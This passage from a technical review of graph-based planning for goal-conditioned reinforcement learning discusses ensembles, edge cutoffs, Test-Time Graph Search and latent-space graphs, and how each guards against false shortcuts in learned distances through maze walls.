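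To their surprise, the mean distance worked as well as the maximum. The tight cutoff may explain this, though they didn't test it. The two rules make different decisions only if at least one prediction reaches 3 steps while the mean stays below 3. If two networks predict 2 steps, for example, the rules differ only when the third predicts at least 3 and less than 5. When the networks disagree about a wall, the third prediction may usually be much larger, in which case both rules remove the edge. Edges kept by the maximum rule have only predictions below 3 steps, so the choice of rule hardly changes their lengths.

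This explanation would not apply to a large ensemble. If one of K networks predicts 20 steps and the others all predict 2, the mean is 2 + 18/K. That is 8 steps with 3 networks but only 2.3 with 64, so averaging would keep the false edge. With 64 networks, the mean plus one standard deviation is 4.5 steps, which is still high enough to remove the edge.

Because each network predicted a probability for every distance, Eysenbach and colleagues also tried a more elaborate rule that combined the whole distributions pessimistically. For each number of steps, they took the lowest probability that any network gave to arriving within that many steps. They then turned these probabilities back into a distribution and used its average. They report only that this worked poorly.

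The rule may have been too cautious. Suppose one network gives equal probability to 1 step and 4 steps, an average of 2.5, and another gives all its probability to 2 steps. The lower of the two networks' probabilities of arriving within 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The combined distribution therefore gives equal probability to 2 and 4 steps, so its average is 3 and the planner removes the edge. Using the larger of the two networks' averages, 2.5, would have kept the edge.

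To save training time, the three networks were also given the same convolutional layers, which process the images. Their predictions became highly correlated and the false shortcuts returned. This is direct evidence that the number of predictions matters less than how independent their errors are.

### Errors that all the networks share

Suppose, as before, that each network wrongly predicts a short distance for one pair in 10,000, and that the planner takes the maximum. A false shortcut then survives only if all the networks make the same error. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, the expected number of surviving false shortcuts depends heavily on whether the errors are independent:

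| Networks | All errors independent | A tenth of each network's errors common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 10 |

A second network removes nearly every false shortcut if the networks' errors are independent, but when they share errors, ten remain whether the ensemble has 2 networks or 200. Removing 90% of the false shortcuts may improve the agent's success much less than expected, because a single remaining one can ruin a route. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation doesn't help with the rest, because the networks give similar estimates for them and the standard deviation is therefore small.

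The networks in an ensemble are likely to share errors at walls. They start from different random weights but have the same architecture, data and loss, and they all receive similar inputs for positions on either side of a thin wall. Kang and colleagues call erroneous generalisation a fundamental bottleneck for goal-conditioned value functions, and they reduced the leaking of values through walls by changing the architecture. If the architecture causes part of the error, retraining it from other random weights may reproduce the error. They didn't test an ensemble, so this is an inference from their result.

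Misleading data can also make the networks agree on a wrong estimate. If they all learn from the same lucky jumps in the teleporter mazes that Bae and colleagues tested, they can all underestimate the distance, and adding more networks would make that wrong estimate look more certain.

### Shared and separate training targets

Even networks with separate weights can come to agree during training if they learn from the same targets. Suppose a recorded step leads from s to s′, and three networks predict that the goal is 2, 2 and 20 steps from s′. If each network uses its own prediction, the targets for s are 3, 3 and 21 steps, so the networks still disagree about s. If all three use the mean prediction of 8 steps, the target for s is 9 steps for each of them, and they learn to agree even though the data still don't show how far away the goal is.

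A shared target based on the maximum would be 21 steps for all three networks. This also removes the disagreement, but it keeps the distance long, which seems safe for a planner. Researchers have often used such shared pessimistic targets, but Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that they can backfire.

They analysed very wide networks, for which they could write down the result of training exactly. In these networks, the values at the next states are weighted sums of the targets at the recorded pairs, with the weights in a matrix C. Let M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which collects the effect of repeated updates. Let e be the part of a network's initial output at the next states that training on the recorded pairs doesn't remove. Both methods subtract a penalty from the average value:

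- With separate targets, the penalty is √E[(M e)²].
- With a shared target of mean minus standard deviation, the penalty is M √E[e²].

Here E is the average over the networks, and the squares and roots apply to each entry. The penalty for separate targets is the root of a square, so it can't be negative. The penalty for shared targets can be negative because M can contain negative weights.

For example, let one row of M be (1, −0.8), and let the two entries of e be independent with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The shared penalty is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the method raises the value by 0.6 when it should lower it. For distances, an estimate meant to be cautious would be too short. The separate penalty is √(1 + 2.56), or about 1.9. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated small random datasets for a linear model 1,000 times. In 221 of these runs, at least one shared penalty had the wrong sign, even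 after excluding runs in which training could diverge.

Shared targets can also make distance estimates too conservative. Suppose each network makes a new independent error at every state, with a standard deviation of half a step. If the target is always the maximum of three predictions, each step back from the goal adds about 0.42 steps to the overestimate, so the estimate for a 10-step distance is about 14.2 steps. With separate targets, each network's errors partly cancel, and the maximum of the three final predictions is about 11.3 steps.

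Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested whether the networks disagree in the right places. Their toy environment is a line from −1 to 1, with a reward near the right end and no data between −0.33 and 0.33. The policy always moves right by 0.1. With separate targets, the networks agreed to the right of the gap and disagreed to the left of it. The states on the left had plenty of data, but their values depended on crossing the gap. A planner needs this warning when the data don't connect two well-covered areas. The shared pessimistic targets gave similar lower estimates here, so their flaw doesn't show up in every problem.

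The largest differences appeared in mazes. The AntMaze tasks of D4RL, an older collection of offline tasks, have a single fixed goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the ensemble's mean value minus a multiple of its standard deviation, with separate targets for each value network. The table compares their success rates, in per cent, with published results for IQL, then the best comparable method.

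| Maze and data | IQL | 4 networks | 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 ± 7.1 | 89.6 ± 2.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 ± 6.2 | 88.6 ± 2.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 ± 14.7 | 72.6 ± 7.0 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 12.2 |

When they switched to shared pessimistic targets, a two-line code change, the agent failed completely with both 4 and 64 networks. They ran these versions with only two random seeds per setting, compared with five for the main method, but a complete failure is hard to attribute to the choice of seeds. The main results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they come from the best of eight settings for each task.

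An and colleagues had more success with shared targets, training every network on the lowest value in the ensemble. On 18 simulated running and hopping tasks, where a score of 100 matches an expert, their method averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning. The type of task may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the data for these locomotion tasks resemble demonstrations for imitation learning, while the mazes require stitching. The mazes are therefore more relevant to a planner. But both studies measured policies, so neither shows how many false shortcuts a graph would contain.

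The networks in the ensemble must predict values, not just the next state. With the exact dynamics that Sims and colleagues used, every model in an ensemble of dynamics models makes the same predictions, so a penalty based on their disagreement is zero and can't correct the values. Sims and colleagues propose making the value estimates themselves pessimistic.

### When networks agree without data

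Giving each network its own training target preserves existing disagreement between the networks but can't create it. An and colleagues found that their method sometimes needed up to 500 networks, apparently because the networks' values changed in similar ways as the action moved away from the recorded one.

The same problem can occur with distances. Suppose three networks all predict that a recorded goal is 1 step away. When the goal moves one unit of length towards and through a wall, their predictions rise by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 steps, to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. If the true distance is 36 steps, the predictions are close together but far too low, and both the mean and the maximum keep the edge. If the predictions had instead risen by 0, 1 and 5 steps, to 1, 2 and 6, both rules would have removed it.

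The solution of An and colleagues is to train the networks to have different slopes. Let h_i be the gradient of network i's value with respect to the action, scaled to length 1. They add to the loss a multiple of

1/(N − 1) · Σ over i ≠ j of h_i · h_j,

where N is the number of networks. The product h_i · h_j is 1 if two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so minimising the sum pushes the gradients apart. They compute it only at recorded actions, where the networks should still agree on the value itself.

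On the hopping tasks, this reduced the number of networks from between 200 and 500 to fewer than 50. The average score over all 18 tasks hardly changed, at 85.2 compared with 84.5. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, with only 5,000 recorded transitions, the score rose from 9.5 to 52.1, averaged over four random seeds.

A graph planner would need a different version of this loss, because this one diversifies the gradients with respect to the action, while the error at a wall usually appears when the goal changes. Diversifying the gradients with respect to the goal might expose more false shortcuts. It would also make the networks disagree more about goals on the near side of the wall, so the planner could lose real edges.

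Osband and colleagues create disagreement by adding a fixed random function to each network. Network k predicts

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a),

where training changes f_k but never p_k. On recorded data, f_k learns to compensate for p_k, so the sums can agree. Elsewhere, f_k has no reason to cancel p_k exactly, and the sums tend to differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that a version of this method, which also adds noise to the data, draws its predictions from the exact Bayesian distribution. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks.

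Osband and colleagues' motivating example is an agent that has never received a reward. An ordinary ensemble may then predict zero for every state, including states absent from the training data. A planner could have a similar problem if training used only goals a few steps away, as Huang and colleagues' restricted relabelling does, because all the networks might then predict short distances for every pair of states. Random functions would make such agreement less likely, but Osband and colleagues designed them to encourage exploration and did not test them in searches over a graph of learned distances.

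Using larger networks may not help either. Ghasemipour and colleagues repeated their experiment on the line with 32 to 32,768 units in the hidden layer. With one standard way of scaling the weights, the disagreement became very small as the networks grew, even though the data still had a gap. With another, the disagreement kept its useful shape. An ensemble's disagreement therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the amount of data.

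Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles could need extra help when the data came only from experts, because the networks had no examples of poor actions, so they added a penalty similar to that of conservative Q-learning. Maze data could have the same gap if they never include an agent running into a wall.

### What an ensemble costs

How much an ensemble slows training depends on the size of the networks and how well the hardware runs them in parallel. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured training speed on one graphics card, relative to a single network. Training ran at 64% of that speed with four separate networks and at 11% with 64 networks. Four networks were faster than conservative Q-learning, which ran at 27%.

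Ensembles that save computation by sharing most of their weights kept much more speed. A network with 64 separate output layers on a common body ran at 88% of full speed. But in the mazes, this design and two other efficient ones failed with most settings. The shared image layers also failed in 2019, and both results suggest that sharing weights to save computation removes the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

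An and colleagues report a smaller slowdown on newer hardware. Training for 1,000 steps took 21.4 seconds with the usual 2 small networks and 44.1 seconds with 500, while memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. Their diversified ensemble needed 30.8 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes on the same task. Networks that process images are much larger, so a large ensemble of them would need far more time and memory.

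*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shared-minimum method often needs a large ensemble to perform stably. The benefit of Boyalakuntla and colleagues' disagreement penalty suggests that disagreement can guide planning as well as training. But their planner optimised short sequences of actions, so the result doesn't show how well an ensemble protects against unreliable value estimates when planning a long route through a graph.

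A larger ensemble also adds computation when a graph planner builds its graph. With 1,000 nodes, three networks need about 3 million predictions and 64 networks need about 64 million. With 4,000 nodes, 64 networks need about a billion. If the planner uses the maximum prediction, it can discard a pair of nodes as soon as the first network predicts a distance at or above the cutoff, because the other networks can't lower the maximum. This doesn't work for the mean. With a cutoff of 3 steps, for example, a first prediction of 4 followed by two predictions of 2 gives a mean below the cutoff.

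## Restricting the graph to short edges

Better training and ensembles make the predicted distances more accurate. A planner can also build its route only from edges with short predicted distances, because longer predictions are more likely to be wrong. Most graph planners do this, but they differ in how they define "short" and in what they do when short edges alone don't connect the start to the goal.

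### Landmark maps

Huang and colleagues built such a planner in 2019. They call its graph a map and its nodes landmarks. To choose the landmarks, the planner draws a large random set of states from the replay buffer. It then repeatedly adds the state that is farthest from all the landmarks chosen so far, a procedure called farthest point sampling. Two landmarks get an edge if their predicted distance is below a threshold τ. The distance from s to g is then

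min over l_0, …, l_k of [ d(s, l_0) + d(l_0, l_1) + … + d(l_(k−1), l_k) + d(l_k, g) ],

where l_0 to l_k are landmarks on the route. Training may never have paired s with g, but the map still gives them a distance if a chain of well-covered pairs connects them.

They use −V as the estimated number of steps, which is itself accurate only for short edges because the values are discounted. For a distance of T steps, the estimate is too low by at most about (1 − γ)T². With γ = 0.99, the estimate is 9.6 for 10 steps and only 63 for 100 steps, while the estimates for ten 10-step edges add up to 96.

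Huang and colleagues also measured the distances directly in a grid of four rooms joined by narrow openings, where they could compute the true shortest paths. Early in training, the map's average relative error was much lower than that of the network alone. The network's longest predicted distances were also shorter than the map's. The researchers suspect this is because the maximum in the Bellman equation favours overestimated values.

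In a large ant maze where the agent received a reward only at the goal, the planner reached 50% success after 2 million training steps, while HIRO, a method that learns a second policy to propose subgoals, stayed at zero. With a more informative reward, the planner reached 90% and HIRO reached 80%. Part of the planner's advantage came from exploration, because farthest point sampling places landmarks at the edge of the area the agent has visited. In a smaller maze with a fixed start, the planner succeeded much more often with farthest point sampling than with uniform sampling.

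### Local and global value errors

Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, identify 𝒯-local optima as the value errors a graph is needed for. They define a 𝒯-local optimum as a state with a higher value than every other state the agent can reach in one step, but a lower value than some state farther away. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value gets stuck there.

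If the goal is d steps away, at least one next state is d − 1 steps away, and a correct goal-conditioned value function gives that state a higher value. Any 𝒯-local optimum is therefore the result of an estimation error. Its depth is the largest k for which the agent can't reach a state with a higher value within k steps.

In the U-shaped corridor, w1 is a 𝒯-local optimum of depth 34 if the values match the graph's distances.

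Bagatella and Martius prove that, given a perfect model and some further conditions, trajectory optimisation gets stuck at a 𝒯-local optimum if its horizon H is no greater than the optimum's depth. If H is greater than the depth of every 𝒯-local optimum, the planner finds a state with a higher value. Looking a few steps ahead therefore fixes local errors but not global ones, which extend beyond the horizon.

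They correct the global errors with a graph. With V = γ^d, adding up distances is the same as multiplying values, so the aggregated value of s for goal g is

V̄(s, g) = max over paths from s to g of V̂(s_0, s_1) · V̂(s_1, s_2) · … · V̂(s_(T−1), s_T).

Their printed formula takes a minimum here, apparently by mistake, because the shortest path has the largest product. The planner uses V̄ instead of the network's own estimate for the last state of each imagined trajectory, and it never gives the agent waypoints. When they tried using waypoints as Eysenbach and colleagues did, the waypoints could be too close together, and the agent slowed down to avoid overshooting them.

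The test used 200,000 transitions per task, which an agent had collected by seeking out situations its model predicted poorly. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over nine seeds.

| Task | Learned policy | Trajectory optimisation | With aggregated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large point maze | 14.4 | 30.1 | 70.5 |
| Pressing buttons in order | 26.7 | 23.2 | 41.0 |
| Pushing an object | 8.3 | 69.3 | 64.7 |
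| Kitchen tasks | 11.0 | 37.9 | 36.5 |

On the first two tasks, which need long plans, aggregation helped, and the 90% confidence intervals with and without it don't overlap. On the other two, looking ahead without aggregation was enough, and the differences are small enough to be noise. The maze test used only three goals. The graph search slowed the agent from three decisions per second to one every three seconds.

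Aggregation corrects an error only if the graph excludes the edge with that error. In the corridor, the short edges used to compute the aggregated values V̄ include the edge from w1 to w19, so V̄ would have the same 𝒯-local optimum.

### Choosing a cutoff

A cutoff that is too small removes edges on the real route and disconnects the graph, while one that is too large lets smaller errors create false shortcuts. For example, an edge that really takes 36 steps passes a cutoff of 3 only if the network underestimates it by more than 33 steps, but it passes a cutoff of 30 if the underestimate is more than 6 steps.

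Experiments from 2019 gave different results on how much the cutoff on edge length matters. Eysenbach and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on it. Huang and colleagues called their planner generally robust to it in an ant maze, noting only that too small a value isolates the landmarks.

A later experiment by Opryshko and colleagues shows both failures. They connected each of 4,000 recorded states to its k nearest neighbours by straight-line distance between body positions, then used HIQL to follow the shortest path. A larger k allows longer edges. The table gives success rates in the giant mazes with stitch data, and the share of attempts for which the graph contained no route.

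| k | Humanoid, success | Humanoid, no route | Ant, success | Ant, no route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 64% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% | 29.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 18.8% | 0% | 66.6% | 0% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |

The best k for the ant is a poor choice for the humanoid. Opryshko and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate at large k to false shortcuts, but longer edges are also harder for the base policy to follow, and the success rates don't separate the two causes.

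Bagatella and Martius avoid tuning the cutoff by using a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm to find the smallest value that still leaves a route from the agent to the goal. That route may still depend on a false edge. Suppose the network predicts 3 steps for the false edge in the corridor. If the real route consists of 2-step edges, the cutoff is 2, which removes the false edge. But if the sampled states leave a 10-step gap in the real route, the cutoff is 3, which keeps the false edge and removes the real route. Bagatella and Martius acknowledge that pruning can fail in this way when the data are sparse.

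### A steep penalty on long edges

Test-Time Graph Search, the method of Opryshko and colleagues, never removes an edge. An edge with predicted length x costs

- x, if x < τ, and
- x · 1000^(x/τ), if x ≥ τ.

With τ = 24, an edge of 36 steps has a weight of 36 × 1000^1.5, or about 1.14 million. Three edges of 20 steps have a total weight of 60 because each is below τ. The search therefore takes the 60-step detour instead of the single 36-step edge.

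The "soft" penalty takes effect abruptly. An edge's weight jumps from 23.9 at 23.9 steps to 24,000 at 24 steps. The longest route in the OGBench mazes takes about 3,000 steps, so in practice the search uses a penalised edge only if no chain of unpenalised edges reaches the goal. Otherwise, it returns the same route as it would with a hard cutoff at τ.

When there is no such chain, a hard cutoff gives no route, while the penalty favours routes whose longest edge is as short as possible. For example, two 30-step edges add up to about 337,000, much less than one 36-step edge. The penalty's effect is close to that of Bagatella and Martius's automatic cutoff.

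Opryshko and colleagues compared the penalty with a hard cutoff, using HIQL as the base learner:

| Maze and data | Penalty | Hard cutoff | No route with the hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, stitch | 81 ± 9% | 66 ± 9% | 25% |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 79 ± 13% | 2 ± 2% | 99% |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 78 ± 5% | 14 ± 14% | 84% |
| Ant, giant, navigate | 66 ± 4% | 67 ± 4% | 11% |
| Humanoid, giant, navigate | 85 ± 6% | 57 ± 9% | 47% |
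| Ant, large, explore | 27 ± 34% | 53 ± 32% | 0% |

The penalty's advantage over the hard cutoff is largest where the cutoff most often leaves no route. The comparison does not sweep over cutoff values, so a larger cutoff might have connected the graph and narrowed the gap.

The hard cutoff's 26-point lead in the last row is probably noise between runs. The cutoff always left a route in this maze, so both rules should have chosen the same routes. Elsewhere, Opryshko and colleagues report 60 ± 26% for the penalty in this maze with the same settings.

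### Test-Time Graph Search on OGBench

The planner randomly samples 4,000 states, 0.4% of the dataset, as its nodes. It computes all the edge costs once, which takes 35 to 100 seconds on one graphics card. Choosing the nodes by clustering took more than 10 minutes and gave no significant improvement. At the start of each attempt, Dijkstra's algorithm finds a route from the node nearest the agent to the node nearest the goal, usually in about a second.

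The agent then follows this fixed route. At every step, it picks its next waypoint according to a second threshold, T:

1. If the predicted distance to the goal is at most T, the base policy heads straight for the goal.
2. Otherwise, the agent finds the waypoint nearest to its current state, without ever moving backwards along the route.
3. Among the later waypoints within a predicted distance of T, it picks the farthest along the route. If there is none, it takes the next waypoint.

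Opryshko and colleagues tested five base learners with eight random seeds each and 50 attempts per task. Besides HIQL, GCIQL and QRL, they used SAW, which trains a single policy from a hierarchical one, and OTA, Ahn and colleagues' method, which learns values at two time scales. The table gives percentage success rates without and with the graph search in the giant mazes with stitch data.

| Base learner | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
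|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 0.0 → 80.9 | 1.4 → 78.6 | 4.4 → 78.1 |
| GCIQL | 0.0 → 98.0 | 0.0 → 32.7 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| QRL | 55.3 → 93.2 | 2.0 → 52.2 | 0.5 → 4.1 |
| SAW | 6.8 → 82.3 | 0.0 → 36.8 | 0.0 → 79.8 |
| OTA | 42.9 → 86.8 | 35.2 → 71.0 | 81.6 → 88.8 |

Most of these gains are far larger than the variation between seeds. GCIQL gains nothing with the humanoid because its policy is unreliable there even over short distances. The search adds less than one point with navigate data in the giant AntMaze, where HIQL already reaches 65.0%.

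In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments, QRL's success rate in the medium AntMaze with stitch data fell from 62.0 ± 9.4% to 40.1 ± 9.4% with the search. This contradicts their claim that the search doesn't lower performance when it can't help.

GCIQL gained between 0 and 2 points on four tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes, presses buttons or operates objects in a small scene. The datasets for these tasks contain few or no states that lie between the start and the goal according to the value function, so the graph offers no useful waypoints. A test based on the longest edge of the planned route can detect this in advance (see "Testing whether the distances can be trusted").

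Two ablations changed how the agent follows the route. Always heading for the next waypoint instead of the farthest one within T lowered success, especially in the giant PointMaze. Planning a new route whenever the agent strayed far from its waypoint seldom helped, and it cut HIQL's success rate with the giant humanoid stitch data from 78% to 33%. Opryshko and colleagues attribute such losses to the agent switching back and forth between routes.

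### Sensitivity to the two thresholds

The best values of τ and T depend strongly on the robot. These are HIQL's success rates with the search, in per cent, in the same three giant mazes:

| τ | T | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 52.2 |
| 24 | 24 | 57.2 | 40.9 | 65.5 |
| 24 | 48 | 80.9 | 19.0 | 78.1 |
| 24 | 96 | 62.6 | 2.2 | 79.8 |
| 48 | 96 | 52.0 | 1.1 | 76.8 |

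The search helps the ant greatly with the first setting and not at all with the last. The middle three rows use the same τ, so the planner builds its routes by the same rule and only the choice of waypoint changes. Raising T from 24 to 96 still cuts the ant's success rate from 40.9% to 2.2%, because the agent skips most of the route.

The waypoint rule can also bring back a false shortcut that the route avoided. Suppose the planner has found the real route through the corridor, but from a state near w1 the network wrongly predicts that w19 is 2 steps away. Since w19 is the farthest waypoint that appears to be within T, the agent heads for it and runs into the wall. Choosing the farthest waypoint that looks close favours underestimates, much as the shortest-path search does. Opryshko and colleagues didn't test how often the rule brings back false shortcuts.

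They chose the thresholds separately for each dataset and base learner, usually after trying one or two settings. They inspected the planned routes, ran one seed, and kept the setting that improved success most. The ant's main result of 78.6% therefore comes from a setting chosen partly from test attempts. With τ = 24 and T = 48, which they used for most of the state-based mazes, the ant reached 19.0 ± 9.2% in the sweep and 48 ± 19% in another comparison. They note that OGBench varies the start and goal positions even with a fixed seed, which may explain part of this gap. Both figures are still far above the 1.4% without a search, and SAW improved a lot without any tuning.

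### Straight-line distances work almost as well

In one experiment, Opryshko and colleagues replaced the learned distances with the straight-line distance between body positions, divided by the average length of a step in the dataset. This measure ignores walls, joint angles and speed. Everything else stayed the same, including the penalty. HIQL reached the following success rates, in per cent:

| Maze and data | No search | Learned distances | Straight-line distances |
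|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, stitch | 0.0 | 80.9 ± 9.0 | 83.0 ± 7.8 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 1.4 | 78.6 ± 13.4 | 60.2 ± 12.0 |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 4.4 | 78.1 ± 5.1 | 72.6 ± 5.7 |
| Humanoid, giant, navigate | 16.0 | 85.3 ± 6.1 | 74.2 ± 17.5 |

A distance measure that doesn't account for walls can work only if short edges rarely cross them, so in these mazes most of the benefit seems to come from breaking the trip into short hops between recorded states rather than from what the value function has learned about the layout. The results also provide little evidence about mazes with thin walls, where two states can be close together but connected only by long routes.

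### Shortcuts below the threshold

Opryshko and colleagues present their penalty partly as a defence against false shortcuts, but like a cutoff, it depends only on an edge's predicted length. In the corridor, a τ small enough to penalise the false edge would also penalise every edge of the real route.

The penalty can even make a false shortcut more attractive. From w10, the real route takes 20 steps and the false one appears to take 22, so a planner without a penalty picks the real route. Suppose τ = 12 and the random sample contains no states between w12 and w18. The real route then needs a 12-step edge. The predicted length of that edge is correct, but the penalty raises its weight to 12,000, so the planner takes the false route and turns back towards the wall.

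This limits what we can conclude from the good maze results. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that ordinary value functions, which others had considered too unreliable to search over, already contain enough local structure for long-range planning. The evidence is strong for the OGBench mazes, where five base learners improved greatly without an ensemble, even though none had been trained for planning.

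The tests with camera images best support the role of the value function, because straight-line distances between body positions aren't available there. In the large AntMaze with images and stitch data, the search raised HIQL's success rate from 28.7% to 66.4 ± 16.0%. With a humanoid and images, however, every base learner stayed below 2%, with or without a search.

The conclusion holds only when there are states along the way, the base policy can travel between them, and extreme underestimates are rare. The straight-line results suggest that such errors may be rare in the mazes because of their layout. In the 2019 image-navigation task, by contrast, Eysenbach and colleagues needed separately trained networks to remove false shortcuts even with a tight cutoff of 3 steps.

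### Graph-Assisted Stitching

Baek and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 with Graph-Assisted Stitching, which trains a distance specifically for the graph. As Opryshko and colleagues describe it, the method learns a representation of states in which distances reflect travel time. It keeps the recorded states that make efficient progress and clusters them into nodes. It also trains its own low-level controller to reach subgoals, so it can't be added to an existing agent.

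This extra training helps most with images. In the giant AntMaze with images, Graph-Assisted Stitching reached 67.2% with navigate data and 51.9% with stitch data, while the best results of Test-Time Graph Search across the five base learners were 19.0% and 35.2%. Without images, in the giant mazes with stitch data, Graph-Assisted Stitching beat the best Test-Time Graph Search result for the ant (86.2% against 78.6%) but not for the humanoid (82.4% against 88.8%).

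Opryshko and colleagues also ran both methods with settings chosen for the ant. With stitch data, Graph-Assisted Stitching fell to 0% in the giant PointMaze and 8% with the humanoid in the giant maze, while Test-Time Graph Search with HIQL reached 73% and 69%. A competitor ran this comparison, and better settings clearly exist for the humanoid, but the results suggest that the planner still needs tuning even when the distance is trained for the graph.

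### Neighbourhood graphs in latent space

A latent world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent changes with the agent's actions. To reach a goal image, the planner usually looks for actions whose predicted final latent is a short straight-line distance from the goal's latent. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a model called LeWM, this distance is reliable only near the goal.

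Their simplest test is a world of two rooms connected by a doorway. For positions within 12 pixels of the goal, the straight-line distance between latents had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true path length. Over the whole world, the correlation was −0.17. Some regions far from the goal looked closer to it than their surroundings did, and the agent got stuck in them. This is the same kind of error as the 𝒯-local optima described by Bagatella and Martius.

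You and colleagues therefore build a graph from the latents of 5,000 training images. Two nodes get an edge if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and the edge's length is the straight-line distance between their latents. If this leaves separate pieces, the shortest possible edges join them. Let D_ij be the length of the shortest path between nodes v_i and v_j. Unless the predicted latent q and the goal latent g are already close neighbours, the distance between them is

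min over i, j of [ ‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖ ],

where v_i is one of the four nodes nearest to q and v_j one of the four nearest to g. As with aggregated values, the graph only scores imagined trajectories and gives the agent no waypoints.

The table shows success rates, in per cent, for the most distant goals. Each rate covers 300 start-goal pairs with three random seeds for the planner. In the middle column, the planner uses the same nodes but replaces D_ij with the straight-line distance between v_i and v_j.

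| Task | Straight line | Straight line between nodes | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 27.3 | 41.3 | 94.6 |
| Moving a two-joint arm | 80.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Moving a cube | 34.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 12.8 | 9.8 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain comes from adding up short distances, since keeping the predictions close to training data helped much less. Errors in the world model don't explain the gain either. When You and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the real simulator, planning with the straight-line distance solved 19% of the most distant two-room tasks, while planning with the graph solved all of them. The cube and block tasks remain difficult, possibly because small differences in contact matter there. Each edge has the same length in both directions, so the graph can't represent a move that the agent can't undo.

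If each node is instead connected to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, that number can be too large, just as a cutoff can. In one set of 100 two-room tasks, success was 96% with 5 neighbours and 98% with 10, but 69% with 30 and 45% with 60. Reducing the graph to 625 nodes lowered success to 57%. Adding nodes creates more false shortcuts when the cutoff is fixed, but it can remove them when the number of neighbours is fixed, because each node's neighbours are then closer. The graphs with 30 or 60 neighbours, and those with fewer nodes, all contained edges through the wall, and the others had none. You and colleagues call the link between these edges and lower success an association, because changing the graph also changes how well it covers the rooms.

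A more direct measurement came from a world model trained with a different random seed. One of its three graphs, built with the standard settings, contained two edges through the wall. The planner solved 69% of the most distant tasks with this graph, compared with 93 to 98% for the eight other graphs from three training seeds. For 33 of the 100 tasks, the shortest path used one of the two false edges, and the planner solved only 16% of those. It solved 96% of the other 67. The two false edges thus account for about nine in ten of the failures, although the graph can have more than 30,000 edges.

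## Planning with uncertain edges and repairing the graph

A cutoff keeps or removes an edge based only on its predicted length. A planner can instead estimate how likely the edge is to work and weigh that against the consequences of a failure. It can also send the agent to try the edge and correct the graph afterwards.

### When an uncertain shortcut is worth trying

In the U-shaped corridor, the route through the wall appears to take 6 steps and the real route takes 40. Suppose the wall may have a gap, and let p be the probability that the agent can travel the edge from w1 to w19. If there is no gap, the agent walks 2 steps to w1, pushes against the wall for 10 steps before giving up, and then follows the corridor for 38 steps, which makes 50. Trying the shortcut is better on average if

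6p + 50(1 − p) < 40,

so p must exceed 10/44, or about 0.23. A shortcut that fails three times out of four is still worth trying, because a failure costs 10 extra steps while a success saves 34.

If the collision also does damage that the user considers as bad as 200 extra steps, a failure counts as 250 steps and p must exceed 210/244, or about 0.86. The right decision can therefore differ between the two cases even though the evidence about the edge is the same.

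Repeated trips lower the threshold. If the agent will make the trip ten times and the wall doesn't change, a gap saves 34 steps on every trip, but a failure sets the agent back only once. So p only has to exceed 0.03 without damage and 0.38 with it.

Researchers have studied such choices since 1991 as the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which some roads may be blocked and the traveller discovers a blockage only on reaching one end of the road. Finding the strategy with the lowest average cost is intractable for large graphs, even when the probabilities of blockage are known and independent. Lamarre and Kelly (2025), in *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*, adapt the problem to Mars rovers, whose operators care more about bad outcomes than about the average. Their planner minimises the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes, by probability. With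 α = 0.1, p in the corridor must exceed 0.92 even without damage.

The planner also handles edges that tend to fail together. If two stretches of ground look alike, the rover may make a short trip to inspect one before committing to a long drive towards the other.

Inspecting an edge before trying it is worth more when failure does damage. *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (2026) describes an earlier rule for agents that incur a penalty for inspecting an edge from a distance: inspect only if the expected saving exceeds the penalty. The paper itself treats observation as free. With p = 0.5, an agent that tries the shortcut blindly needs 28 steps on average, and one that knows in advance whether the shortcut works needs 23, so looking saves 5 steps. With the damage included, the blind agent should take the safe route, and looking saves 17 steps.

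### What an uncertainty penalty assumes

The same sum gives a weight for each edge. Let x be the predicted length of an edge and c the extra cost if it fails. The edge's expected cost is then

x + (1 − p)c.

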